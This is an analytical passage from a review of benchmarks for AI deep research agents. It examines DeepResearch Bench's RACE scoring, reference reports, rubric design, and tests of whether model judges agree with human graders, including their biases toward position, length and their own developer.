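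Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of absolute scores, and they liken scores of 45 and 50 to human scores of 90 and 100. This comparison understates the gap, because under their formula a report that scores 45 has received about 82% of the reference report's marks, not 90%.

Large differences in score are no longer possible at the top of the scale. In September 2026, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gave scores for four agents, from 50.21 for Google's to 55.25 for the report's own agent, built by the Chinese company Meituan. A score of 55.25 means about 23% more marks than the reference, which is possible only if the references average roughly 8.1 out of 10 or less. OpenAI's agent scored 54.95, and the 0.30 gap between it and Meituan's is worth about a tenth of a mark.

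The same arithmetic limits how high a particular reference can have scored. In an example from *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), one report on how the world's wealthiest governments invest scored 58.24 for insight. Even if that report was given the maximum of 10, the reference must have been given 7.2 or less.

### References written by Google's agent

Du and colleagues selected the reference reports from those that Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote in April 2025. According to the LongCat report, the benchmark was still using them in September 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the first judge, and Google's agent came first in the original results. Sharma and colleagues object that having a model write both the criteria and the reference report is circular and leaves little room for human oversight.

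A weak reference need not distort the ranking, because all the agents are compared with the same reference on a given task. If the judge gives that reference the same mark each time, the agent with the higher mark gets the higher score, whatever the reference's quality. The ranking would suffer if the judge favoured reports that resembled the reference, for example in their structure or choice of subtopics. Google's agent would then have an advantage over an equally good agent that writes differently. The benchmark now uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge, which removes one of Google's roles but raises a similar question about OpenAI's agent.

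The defence of references is that judges are too generous without them. In preliminary tests, Du and colleagues found that a judge tends to give uniformly high marks to reports it reads alone. They then compared several versions of RACE with experts' opinions on 50 Chinese tasks. Four agents had written a report for each task, and three experts scored every report. The researchers measured pairwise agreement, which is how often RACE and the experts preferred the same one of two reports:

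| Version of RACE | Pairwise agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Complete | 71.3% |
| Without any weights | 71.1% |
| With the same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| Without the reference | 66.6% |
| One overall mark, with no criteria or reference | 58.9% |

Removing the reference did more harm than removing any other single part. The difference of 4.8 percentage points is about 14 of the 300 pairs, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The weights made almost no difference, although setting them is the first step of the method. The result for a single overall mark is consistent with what Wang, Ming and colleagues found for LiveResearchBench, where they rejected ratings from 0 to 10 after finding less than 60% agreement with people.

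But this test only compared using a reference with using none, so it doesn't show that Google's agent was a good choice to write the references. Du and colleagues could test that by replacing the references with reports by other agents or by people, and checking whether the agreement or the ranking changes. They already have the experts' scores, and judging cost them only about 13 cents per query.

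### What a score of 50 means elsewhere

Some later papers describe the references incorrectly. For example, *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* calls them "expert reference reports", which would imply that any score above 50 means outperforming human experts.

*Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (2026) makes a different mistake. Its system, ADORE, scored 52.65 on DeepResearch Bench and 64.11 on a private set of tasks derived from company documents, with references that the paper describes as human-written. The paper interprets the second score as a 14.11% improvement on the human reports. By the RACE formula, 64.11 means that ADORE earned about 79% more marks than the references. The references must therefore have averaged at most about 5.6 out of 10, a score that the judge's instructions describe as average. The documents may have been good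 for their original readers, who knew the background and didn't need everything that the criteria require. Beating them is weak evidence that ADORE would beat an expert given the same task.

Other benchmarks use reports by other agents as the reference. *AgentDisCo* (2026) applies RACE to its own set of queries and uses its own agent's reports as references, so a score of 50 means a report is as good as AgentDisCo's. *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes DeepConsult, a set of business questions on which a judge compares each report with a baseline, commonly one by OpenAI's agent. The judge sees the two reports in random order and records a win, loss or tie. Win rates can range from 0 to 100%, which avoids RACE's low ceiling, but they don't distinguish a narrow win from an overwhelming one.

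### References written by people

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with human-written references point by point. It has 1,050 samples of 11 kinds of professional work, such as summarising a legal case, writing a clinical note or describing a molecule. Experts wrote or helped to refine a list of what each kind of document must contain. A summary of a legal case, for example, must cover 26 items, including the cause of action, the law it relies on and the remedy sought.

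A language model, usually GPT-4o, extracts the human reference's content for each item. A second model does the same for the answer under test, and GPT-4o compares the results. Suppose the reference lists damages and an injunction as what the plaintiffs wanted, while the answer lists only damages. The item counts towards precision because everything in the answer is also in the reference, but it doesn't count towards recall because the answer omits the injunction. The final score, F1, combines precision and recall.

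The best of 11 models scored only 26.8%. The models produced content for more than 67% of the required items, but much of it didn't match the reference. Many of those wrong answers would have earned credit under a rubric that required only that a summary mention the remedy.

Comparing answers with a reference suits tasks where the supplied documents largely determine the answer. A court filing states what the plaintiffs wanted, so two good summaries should agree on that. But for the cold-chain request from DRACO, a good report would lose marks if it recommended different equipment from the reference. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that relying on existing references limits ExpertLongBench to academic and professional tasks.

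Human references also take a long time to write. A skilled legal practitioner needs more than 10 hours to summarise a complex case, so 100 summaries would take over 1,000 hours. These summaries average only 851 tokens, while deep research agents' reports run to at least 5,000. Human references of that length are probably practical only where someone has already written them for another purpose, and those have the same problem as ADORE's company documents.

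### Who writes the rubric

A rubric can leave more room than a reference for different good answers. For the cold-chain task, it could require a recommendation with a cost per dose without specifying which vehicle to recommend. Much then depends on who decides what to require. Benchmark builders have divided this work between people and models in several ways:

| Benchmark | Who writes the first draft | Who reviews it | How the judge marks a criterion |
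|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues | An expert | Two more experts | Met, partly met or unmet |
| DRACO, Zhong and colleagues | An expert working with a model | Two more subject experts and an AI expert | Met or unmet |
| LiveResearchBench, Wang, Ming and colleagues | GPT-5 | Several groups of experts | Yes or no |
| DeepResearch Arena, Wan and colleagues | A model | Nobody | A score |

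DeepResearch Bench belongs in the last group because the judge writes its criteria. DeepResearch Bench II falls in between because its criteria are extracted and revised.

Writing rubrics with a model's help saves a lot of time. For DRACO, Zhong and colleagues recruited 26 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. A first draft usually took 45 to 60 minutes, and the finished rubrics average 39 criteria, so each criterion took little more than a minute. The figure for ResearchRubrics is an hour or more per criterion, which includes writing the prompts and reviewing everything, but that extra work can't explain the whole difference. In a minute, an expert can tell whether a criterion is relevant but can rarely check a fact in it. The reviewers therefore do much of the checking in DRACO, and they returned about 10% of the rubrics at the final stage.

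Sharma and colleagues avoided model drafts entirely because of the risk of anchoring, where a reviewer may correct the criteria in the draft without noticing what the model left out. This risk is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

The review process for LiveResearchBench shows how anchoring could happen. Annotators labelled each criterion as appropriate, inappropriate, valid but unnecessary, or in need of modification. They had no label for a missing criterion, although the last group of experts could still refine the checklists. For the question about the American market for business AI services, GPT-5's criteria on market size and the focus on the United States merely restate the question. An expert writing the criteria from scratch might have added a requirement that the question doesn't mention, such as explaining why firms' estimates of the market disagree.

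DRACO explicitly allowed the second expert on each rubric to propose missing criteria, which should reduce the problem. A direct test would have two groups of experts write rubrics for the same 20 tasks, with only one group given a model's draft, and a third group judge which rubrics omit something important. At DRACO's pace, the drafting would take about 40 hours.

Wan and colleagues, who built DeepResearch Arena, argue that human grading is subjective, inconsistent and expensive, and that handwritten criteria don't scale. They say that having one model write the checklist and a separate one apply it reduces bias. In their experiments, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash did both jobs, so it could miss the same things when grading that it missed when writing the checklist. Their experiments also weaken their argument about scale. DeepResearch Arena has more than 10,000 tasks, but to save money they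 tested agents on only 100 of them, about as many as Sharma and colleagues wrote rubrics for by hand.

### From verdicts to a score

In ResearchRubrics, each criterion has a weight from -5 to +5. A weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, marks a criterion as mandatory, and the rest are optional. Negative criteria describe faults, such as a false statement or an irrelevant digression, so a report that "meets" one loses points. The judge's verdict counts as 1 for met, 0.5 for partly met and 0 for unmet. The score is the sum of the weights multiplied by the verdicts, divided by the sum of the positive weights. A rubric with four criteria might work out like this:

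| Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | Met | 5 |
| +4 | Partly met | 2 |
| +2 | Unmet | 0 |
| -3 | Met | -3 |

The report scores 4 out of 11 points, or 36%. Without the fault it would have scored 64%. Under a stricter version that treats "partly met" as unmet, it scores 2 out of 11, or 18%. The stricter version lowers real agents' scores by less. Google's agent fell from 67.7% to 61.5% and OpenAI's from 66.4% to 59.7%, with no change in the ranking. The judge's verdicts also matched people's more closely without the "partly met" option.

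Sharma and colleagues define mandatory criteria as ones "without which the response is fundamentally flawed", but a report doesn't have to meet them to pass. These criteria only carry more weight, so a report that misses one still collects points for the others it meets. The researchers acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a sound report without much polish. To tell which, a reader would have to look at the mandatory criteria separately.

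Zhong and colleagues penalize dangerous answers heavily. Positive weights in DRACO go up to 20, while penalties are typically 10 to 25 points outside medicine, 50 for harmful clinical guidance and up to 500 for dangerous medical recommendations. Scores can't go below zero. The average medical rubric has about 29 positive criteria, so a report that met all of them but incurred the 500-point penalty would score zero unless those criteria averaged more than 17 points each.

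They also publish an unweighted pass rate, which counts the positive criteria that a report meets and the negative ones that it avoids. This rate doesn't depend on anyone's choice of weights, but the same dangerous medical report would pass about 33 of 34 criteria, or 97%. An empty report would pass about 11% of the criteria in an average DRACO rubric, because it contains none of the faults. The weighted score is clearly the better guide for medical advice, and the pass rate is more useful for checking whether a ranking depends on the weights.

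About half of DRACO's 3,934 criteria concern factual accuracy, and 415 are negative. Negative criteria are most common in presentation, where they make up 32% of the total, probably because it is easier to list faults in writing than to specify good writing. They also discourage padding. Under a rubric with only positive criteria, an agent can add doubtful material without losing points, and some of it may happen to meet a criterion.

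### What happened when a model rewrote the rubrics

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve expert-written rubrics by rephrasing each criterion and expanding it with qualifications and examples. They compared a judge's verdicts with those of nine human annotators, who had graded 303 reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, which is 1 if the two always agree and gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones.

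| Agent whose reports were graded | Experts' wording | Model's rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| Perplexity | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| OpenAI | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Agreement fell by about 0.2 for all three agents, probably because the rewriting changed the meaning or emphasis of some criteria. Adding a few short examples to the experts' criteria had raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03, so length alone doesn't seem to be the problem. A criterion such as "cites relevant studies" is easier to apply consistently if it names one or two.

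Sharma and colleagues conclude that "expert curation cannot be replaced by automated expansion". Their result is a good reason not to let a model embellish finished criteria, at least without checking that the meaning is unchanged, but it is only weak evidence about rubrics that a model writes from scratch. They describe only one set of human verdicts, so the people probably graded against the original wording while the judge used the expanded wording. If so, some of the disagreement between the people and the judge arose because they were answering different questions. With a rubric written from scratch, both would read the same words.

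The test also measures whether people and the judge apply a criterion in the same way, not whether the criterion is worth having. A rubric whose only criterion was that the report have a title would produce almost perfect agreement but be useless. To compare rubrics written by experts and models fairly, researchers would have to check which ones give higher scores to the reports that experts prefer.

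### Rubrics learned from people's preferences

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, apply this kind of test to rubrics written by models. They generated research questions automatically, produced several reports for each and kept the best two. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree then compared the reports, with three people judging each of the 5,651 pairs and the majority deciding.

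The researchers used these preferences to train a model to write rubrics. For each question, the model writes several rubrics, and a judge uses each one to score both reports. The model gets a reward if the rubric gives the preferred report the higher score and a penalty if it doesn't. It also gets a smaller reward for rubrics that another model rates as coherent and complete. People only have to say which report they prefer, which is much quicker than writing criteria, and the trained model can write rubrics for questions that have no human preferences.

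Lv and colleagues tested the results on the tenth of the pairs that they had set aside for the purpose:

| How the judge scored the reports | Agreement with people's preference |
|---|---|
| General criteria written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 scoring each report, with no rubric | 60.3% |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Rubrics by the trained model | 65.7% |

The trained model did best, although it is much smaller than GPT-5. Before training, its rubrics reached only 58.5%. GPT-5's own rubrics were only half a percentage point more accurate than its overall impression of each report, a difference of about three pairs in a test of roughly 565. Having a model write out its criteria can still make a score easier to inspect.

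The poor result for general criteria shows that criteria written by people still need to fit the question. Du and colleagues' method lost only 3 points when it used the same criteria for every task, which seems to conflict with this result, but the choice of reports explains much of the difference. Du and colleagues compared four agents of varying quality and also gave the judge a reference, whereas Lv and colleagues chose pairs of reports of similar quality. General criteria may be good enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to tell two strong agents apart.

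Lv and colleagues treat 71.4%, the rate at which two of their annotators agreed, as a practical upper limit for their method. This limit is too low, because the method's target is the majority vote of three people, which is more reliable than one person's judgment. Individual annotators agreed with the majority, which includes their own votes, about 86% of the time. The trained model may therefore have more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest.

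They also used the learned rubrics to train a research agent, which scored 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench. The same agent trained with GPT-5's rubrics scored 43.4. By the RACE formula, the agent earned 97% of the reference report's marks with the learned rubrics and 77% with GPT-5's. This is a large gain, but models wrote the criteria and references that RACE uses, so people might not see as large an improvement.

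A learned rubric can only reflect what the annotators noticed. Their instructions mentioned usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question, and an earlier filter had removed reports with obvious factual errors. They could easily have missed a false but plausible figure, just as users of Search Arena overlooked irrelevant citations. Benchmark builders could use a model trained this way to draft criteria for usefulness and clarity, and reserve their experts' time for criteria that state facts or penalise dangerous advice.

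## Testing whether a model judge can be trusted

A model judge is useful if it grades reports much as competent people do. Researchers check this by having people grade some of the same reports, choosing a measure of agreement, and comparing the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. They need this comparison because experts often prefer different reports. A judge that matches experts 70% of the time is about as good as another expert if experts match one another 70% of the time, but poor if they match one another 95% of the time. Researchers then test for biases that a single agreement figure can hide, such as a preference for long reports.

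### The human study behind DeepResearch Bench

Du and colleagues studied RACE on 50 Chinese tasks. More than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise graded reports by Google's, OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents and Grok, with three graders per task. The graders got only basic criteria, and none graded more than three tasks, so that a few people's tastes wouldn't dominate. The grading took 225 hours, or about 22 minutes per report for each grader. That is enough time to follow the argument but not to open many of the sources, and Du and colleagues themselves estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes.

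RACE's agreement with people on pairs of reports was 71.3%, slightly higher than the 68.4% agreement between people. Du and colleagues describe RACE as surpassing the agreement among experts.

Whether that comparison is fair depends on how they calculated it. According to their appendix, they compared RACE with the average of the three graders' scores. That would give the judge an advantage, because an average of three opinions is steadier than a single opinion and so easier to match. But the published percentages don't fit that description. One variant of RACE scored 70.89%, which isn't a whole number of pairs out of 300 but is 638 out of 900. They may have compared RACE with each grader separately, which would be fair, or averaged three runs of the judge.

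Either way, the difference of 2.9 points is about nine pairs out of 300, which chance could easily produce. The result is good evidence that the judge did about as well as one more grader would have, but not that it did better.

Another useful comparison would be with a rule that ignores the reports' content and always ranks Google's first, then OpenAI's, Perplexity's and Grok's. Because the four agents differed in quality, this rule would probably match people's preferences well over half the time. If it reached 65%, reading the reports would be adding little. Du and colleagues have the data to calculate the rule's score.

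The study didn't include the 50 English tasks, so the agreement figure covers only half the benchmark. Long-JudgeBench, a newer test of judges, doesn't fill this gap because it reuses the same 50 Chinese tasks, 200 reports and human gradings (*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, 2026). A judge that does well on that part has only passed the same test again. Long-JudgeBench also adds a multilingual set of documents that keep their tables, figures and layout, with scores from 0 to 10 for logical structure, presentation and bias checking. That set is a better check on whether a judge works outside Chinese, though its three scores don't measure factual accuracy.

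### Why a correlation of 99.5% says little

Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 99.5% between RACE's scores and people's. They calculated it from only four points, one per agent, each pairing the agent's average RACE score over the 50 tasks with its average score from people.

Those points also fall into two groups. On the full benchmark, RACE gave Google's and OpenAI's agents 48.9 and 47.0, and Perplexity's and Grok 42.3 and 40.2. A judge that reversed the order within both groups would still correlate with these scores at 84%. The study includes a clearer warning, which is the result for a bare prompt that simply asked the judge to score each report:

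| Measure | Bare prompt | RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the four agents' averages | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Agreement on pairs of reports | 58.9% | 71.3% |
| Average correlation within a task | 40.3% | 60.2% |

The bare prompt did only a little better than guessing on individual pairs, yet its correlation looks almost perfect because errors on individual reports largely cancel out across 50 tasks.

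The last row covers only 37 tasks. Du and colleagues left out the other 13 because the graders disagreed so much that the differences between the reports' scores were no larger than chance would produce. Leaving them out is sensible when testing a judge, since those tasks have no clear human opinion for it to match. But three qualified people couldn't establish which reports were better on about a quarter of the tasks.

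The right measure of a judge depends on what the judge is for. Mistakes that cancel out over many tasks are tolerable when ranking agents by their average scores, but not when choosing between two reports or rewarding an agent during training. Hwang, Kishore and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a study of ScholarQA-CS2, which is a benchmark of research questions from users. They compare the benchmark's results with people's preferences separately for whole systems, individual answers and individual metrics, and examine how the annotators' expertise affects the outcome. They recommend that researchers consider and report all of these more carefully. Averaging doesn't remove errors that always favour the same agent, so a high correlation can't replace tests for bias.

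### Why partial credit lowers agreement

A rubric lets researchers compare a judge with people one criterion at a time. For ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues compared three judge models with their nine annotators. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no grading and 0.53 to 0.57 when "partly met" was added as a third option.

Much of this difference arises because macro F1 averages one score per verdict, so a verdict that people and the judge use differently can pull the whole figure down. Suppose that people and a judge grade the same 100 criteria as follows (the numbers are invented):

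| People's verdict | Judge says met | Judge says partly met | Judge says unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| Partly met | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Unmet | 2 | 6 | 22 |

The F1 scores are 0.82 for "met", 0.73 for "unmet" and only 0.32 for "partly met", giving a macro F1 of 0.62. Counting "partly met" as "unmet" raises the macro F1 to 0.82 for the same verdicts, because disagreements between those two labels no longer matter. Guessing also scores better with fewer options, at about 0.5 for two equally common verdicts and 0.33 for three.

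Sharma and colleagues created their yes/no verdicts by merging the two lower options after the grading. They conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power". The ambiguity is real, since people and models evidently disagree about what counts as "partly met". But the test can't show whether a judge given only two options from the start would grade more accurately. A benchmark builder could find out by running the judge again with a yes/no prompt.

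They report a remaining gap of 12 to 17 points between the judges and the best human agreement, which implies that people reached about 0.88. The judge in DeepResearch Bench did better, matching people as well as they matched one another. This is probably because people disagree less about a specific criterion than about a report's overall quality, so more of the judge's disagreements with them are mistakes. The judges disagreed with people slightly more often on criteria about references and combining information. They disagreed less often on mandatory criteria, which is reassuring because those carry the most weight.

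### One set of reports, three judges

A judge can be very consistent and still give scores that another judge wouldn't. Zhong and colleagues had three models grade the same seven systems on DRACO with the same rubrics:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity's agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2 | 43.3 | 70.3 |
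| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Google's agent | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI's agent (o3) | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |
| OpenAI's agent (o4-mini) | 41.9 | 25.3 | 41.7 |

The top system's score varies by as much as 25 points depending on the judge. When Gemini 3 Pro graded everything five times, the standard deviation for each system was only 0.2 to 0.4 points. That deviation measures how consistently one judge applies the rubric, but a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty in the score itself.

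The first four systems keep their places under all three judges, but OpenAI's o3 agent and Claude Opus 4.5 change order, though Zhong and colleagues call the ranking stable. The o3 agent leads Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points when Gemini 3 Pro is the judge, but trails it by 0.2 under GPT-5.2 and by 9.3 under Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The choice of judge also changes the sizes of the gaps between systems. Perplexity's agent beats Claude Opus 4.6, the model it runs on, by 10.7 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and by 5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The estimate of how much Perplexity's own engineering contributes is therefore about twice as large with Gemini 3 Pro.

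They chose Gemini 3 Pro as the main judge after an internal study of how well models agreed with people, but they give no agreement rate when explaining the choice. Without one, readers can't tell whether GPT-5.2 is too strict or the other two are too lenient. Experts could help settle this by grading a random sample of 400 criteria, enough to estimate each judge's agreement with them to within about four or five percentage points.

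The choice of judge mattered less in the study by Du and colleagues. Four models from three companies agreed with people on 68.1% to 71.3% of pairs, and the differences could be due to chance. OpenAI's o4-mini came within half a percentage point of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed most often, and cost 4 cents per task instead of 13. But agreement on pairs doesn't measure how strict a judge is, because a judge that takes 20 points off every report still prefers the same ones.

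### Self-preference

Judges may also favour text from models made by the same company, and the DRACO scores offer some evidence of this. Changing the judge from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raises the scores of the two plain Claude models by 12.0 and 10.3 points, and those of the two versions of Perplexity's agent, which also run on Claude, by 3.1 and 5.0. Google's agent gains 2.4 points, while OpenAI's two agents lose 0.2 and 2.7.

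Length could produce a similar pattern. The two plain Claude models produced the least output, at 6,174 and 8,143 tokens on average, and gained the most. The o3 agent produced the most, at 24,944 tokens, and lost the most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may give short answers higher scores than Gemini 3 Pro does. One comparison offers weak evidence for self-preference instead. OpenAI's o4-mini agent wrote less than the Opus 4.5 version of Perplexity's agent, but it lost slightly while Perplexity's gained.

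GPT-5.2 shows no sign of favouring agents made by OpenAI, its own developer. It gave them only about 60% of the scores that Gemini 3 Pro did, the lowest share for any system. Self-preference therefore seems to vary between models, so benchmark builders have to test for it in the judge they intend to use.

DeepResearch Bench looks more exposed to self-preference, since Google's model originally graded Google's agent against references by Google's agent. But with a correlation of 99.5%, people's average scores must also have put Google's agent at or near the top, at least on the Chinese tasks. Self-preference therefore probably didn't create the agent's lead, though it may have widened it.

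### Order and length

When a judge compares two reports, their order can affect its choice. Du and colleagues swapped the order of the agent's report and the reference, and the judge's agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.6%, a difference of about five pairs.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect more directly by having GPT-5.5 make 6,783 comparisons in both orders. It picked the same winner, or called a tie both times, in 91.1% of them. It reversed its choice in 6.5%, and in the rest it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. When several judges were tested on 20 tasks, GPT-5.5 reversed 6.3% of its choices, DeepSeek's v4.1-flash 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15.3%.

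Models sometimes change their verdict even when they see the same input twice, so not every reversal is due to the order of the reports. Wu and colleagues separated the two effects in a smaller test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 92.1% of the time when they repeated a comparison exactly, but only 83.2% when they swapped the reports. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 94.4% and 89.4%. Gemini was weakest on readability, where it picked whichever report came first in all 20 of its reversals. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes a steady preference for one position, but it doubles the number of comparisons.

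Length is harder to deal with, because a longer report may really be better. ResearchRubrics (Sharma and colleagues) found that an agent's longer reports tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's agents. Length therefore explains only 6 to 8% of the variation in those two agents' scores. Google's reports averaged about 7,500 words, OpenAI's 6,300 and Perplexity's 1,800, and the agents' scores ranked in the same order.

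Sharma and colleagues suggest that long reports may meet more criteria because they contain more information, or that the judge may be more likely to mark a criterion as met in a long report. They propose experiments that vary the length while keeping the information the same. A simpler first step could be to compare the judge's grades with those that people have already given all 303 reports. If the judge is biased towards length, it should mark more criteria as met than people do when a report is long, but not when it is short.

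### Do benchmark scores match a person's choice?

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still give the higher score to a report that a reader likes less. Wu and colleagues tested how often this happens. For each of CompareDR's 40 tasks, which come from three earlier benchmarks, they collected reports from seven agents and sampled two pairs. One reviewer read all 80 pairs without knowing which agents had written them, and chose the better report or called a tie. The researchers then compared these choices with the results of four automatic methods:

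| Method | Agreement with the reviewer | 95% interval | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own scoring | 63.75% | 52.50–73.75% | 0.368 | 0.589 |
| OpenRS, which writes criteria for each pair | 78.75% | 68.75–87.50% | 0.634 | 0.614 |
| Plain direct comparison | 83.75% | 76.25–91.25% | 0.709 | 0.596 |
| Wu and colleagues' own method | 86.25% | 77.50–93.75% | 0.746 | 0.602 |

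Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the plain comparison, GPT-5.5 reads both reports and picks the better one. The 20-point gap between this and the benchmarks' own scoring amounts to 16 pairs, too many to put down to chance.

Ties hide part of the gap between the two methods rather than creating it. The reviewer called seven ties and had a preference on the other 73 pairs. Wu and colleagues state no rule for when two benchmark scores count as tied, but the three published measures are consistent only if the benchmarks' scoring produced about six ties, roughly three of them correct, and the direct comparison found none of the reviewer's seven. On the 73 pairs where the reviewer had a preference, the benchmarks' scoring must then have matched it about 66% of the time and the direct comparison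 about 92%. The two methods still have nearly equal macro F1 scores because macro F1 gives ties a third of the weight, although they make up under a tenth of the pairs.

The choice of judge model probably explains some of the gap. GPT-5.5 made the direct comparisons, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the ResearchRubrics criteria, which cover 24 of the 80 pairs. When GPT-5.5 scored reports one at a time against Wu and colleagues' own criteria, agreement reached 77.5%, only five pairs short of the direct comparisons. Scoring reports separately is therefore not the main weakness, and better criteria or a stronger judge could close much of the gap.

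Some disagreement is also legitimate, because the score and a reader's preference can reflect different qualities. More than half the pairs come from DeepResearch Bench II, which mostly counts how many of an expert article's facts a report contains. A reader may reasonably prefer a report with fewer of those facts and a clearer argument.

The biggest weakness is that only one person, a member of the project team, reviewed the pairs, so we can't measure how often people would agree with each other. The direct comparison agreed with the reviewer 84% of the time, well above the 68% at which Du and colleagues' graders agreed with one another. The pairs may have been easier, since Wu and colleagues deliberately included some with large gaps in score, or the reviewer's taste may resemble GPT-5.5's. A second reviewer working at the pace of Du and colleagues' graders could read the same pairs in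 about 60 hours.

Several of the researchers work for Meituan, whose agent, LongCat-DeepResearch, came second in their ranking with 82.62 points to OpenAI's 83.08. Four of them also co-wrote the technical report on that agent. LongCat scored only 68.77 on the set of reports used in the human study. The main ranking uses a different set, but the six other agents' scores differed by less than 1.5 points between the two. The reviewer didn't see the agents' names, but people who build an agent may recognise its style. These are good reasons to treat LongCat's place in the ranking with caution. The researchers' ties to Meituan matter less for the agreement figures, because those favour their own elaborate method over the plain comparison by only two pairs.

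Wu and colleagues' method looks up selected claims and can change its marks accordingly, but it matched the reviewer on 69 pairs with or without this step. Agreement was lowest on the quality of evidence (58.75%). The reviewer received the two reports and a set of definitions but may not have opened the sources, and detecting a false claim doesn't improve a judge's agreement with a reviewer who missed it.

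### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers can avoid this problem by damaging a report themselves, so that they know which version is worse. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one small, plausible error into an agent's work. Two annotators confirmed that only the edited version contained the error and that the edit had caused no other major problem. The resulting test, REFLECT, has 200 damaged reports, 140 cases of damaged reasoning and 132 of damaged tool use, such as a misread search result. A judge scores the original and the damaged version separately and passes if the original scores higher.

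None of the 14 judge models did well. The best results were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. These figures can't be compared with a 50% chance rate, because a judge also fails if it gives both versions the same score. Qwen3-32B passed none of the reasoning cases, almost certainly because it gave tied scores, not because it scored the flawed versions higher. A tie is still a serious failure for a benchmark, since a report with a planted falsehood then scores as well as one without it.

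Judges caught many more errors when they graded one part of a report at a time. With a rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 32.5% of the errors when it graded whole reports and 56.9% when it graded passages. GPT-5.4 went from 38.0% to 55.3%. Without the rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 23.2% of the errors even when it graded passages. But some faults, such as an answer that strays from the question, are easier to see in the whole report. A benchmark builder could have the judge grade each section for accuracy and then the complete report for relevance.

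Wu and colleagues used a related test that includes improvements. They took 40 reports and had a model produce a better, a worse and an equally good version of each, which people then confirmed. A scoring method had to recognise which was which:

| Method | Better versions recognised | Worse versions recognised | Equal versions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 17 of 39 |
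| Each benchmark's own scoring | 21 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 6 of 39 |
| Wu and colleagues' own method | 32 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 26 of 39 |

RACE was right 41% of the time and the benchmarks' own scoring 36%, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. These figures are generous because Wu and colleagues chose how large a difference counts as a tie to suit each method on these same reports. The methods again used different judge models, so the table is a poor guide to which method is best. It is more useful for judging how noisy the scores are. The benchmarks' own scoring registered a change in 33 of the 39 revisions that people considered as good as the original, so a small difference between two reports' scores on one task means very little.

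### Citation checks and the truth of a claim

Judges are more reliable when the question is narrower. FACT, the citation test in DeepResearch Bench, checks only whether a cited page supports the statement attached to it. Du and colleagues have a model extract each statement with its web address and remove duplicates. A program then fetches the page's text, and the model decides whether that text supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statements that pass, averaged over the tasks, and "effective citations" is the average number that pass per report.

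The researchers compared the judgments of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with people's on 100 statements. It agreed with them on 96% of the statements they considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. If its error rates were the same for every agent, correcting for them would raise Google's citation accuracy from 81% to about 83% and Perplexity's from 90% to about 93%, without changing their order. FACT's citation accuracy is more informative alongside its count of supported citations. Google's agent had 111 supported citations per report and about 25 unsupported ones, while Perplexity's had 31 and about three.

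A supported statement can still be false. If a report on vaccine transport cites a manufacturer's brochure for a refrigerator's failure rate, FACT checks that the brochure contains the figure, not whether the figure is accurate. It gives a brochure the same weight as an independent field trial. A true statement can also fail, if the agent cites the wrong page for it. FACT does not check statements without a citation, so an agent could score well by citing only its safest claims.

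Mismatched citations are still worth catching. In one report that Wu and colleagues checked, Google's agent cited a study for the operating temperatures of a spinning cone column, a machine that removes alcohol from wine, but the study was about a different process with no moving parts.

To find out whether a claim is true, a judge has to look beyond the cited page. The checking agent in *DeepFact* splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the wider literature for each and weighs what it finds. This is also research, so the agent can fail in the same ways as the report. It may miss an important paper, overlook a qualification in a paper it finds, or skip a minor claim in a long sentence. Wu and colleagues found similar mistakes in their own fact-checking, including lower marks for claims whose sources the checker couldn't open.

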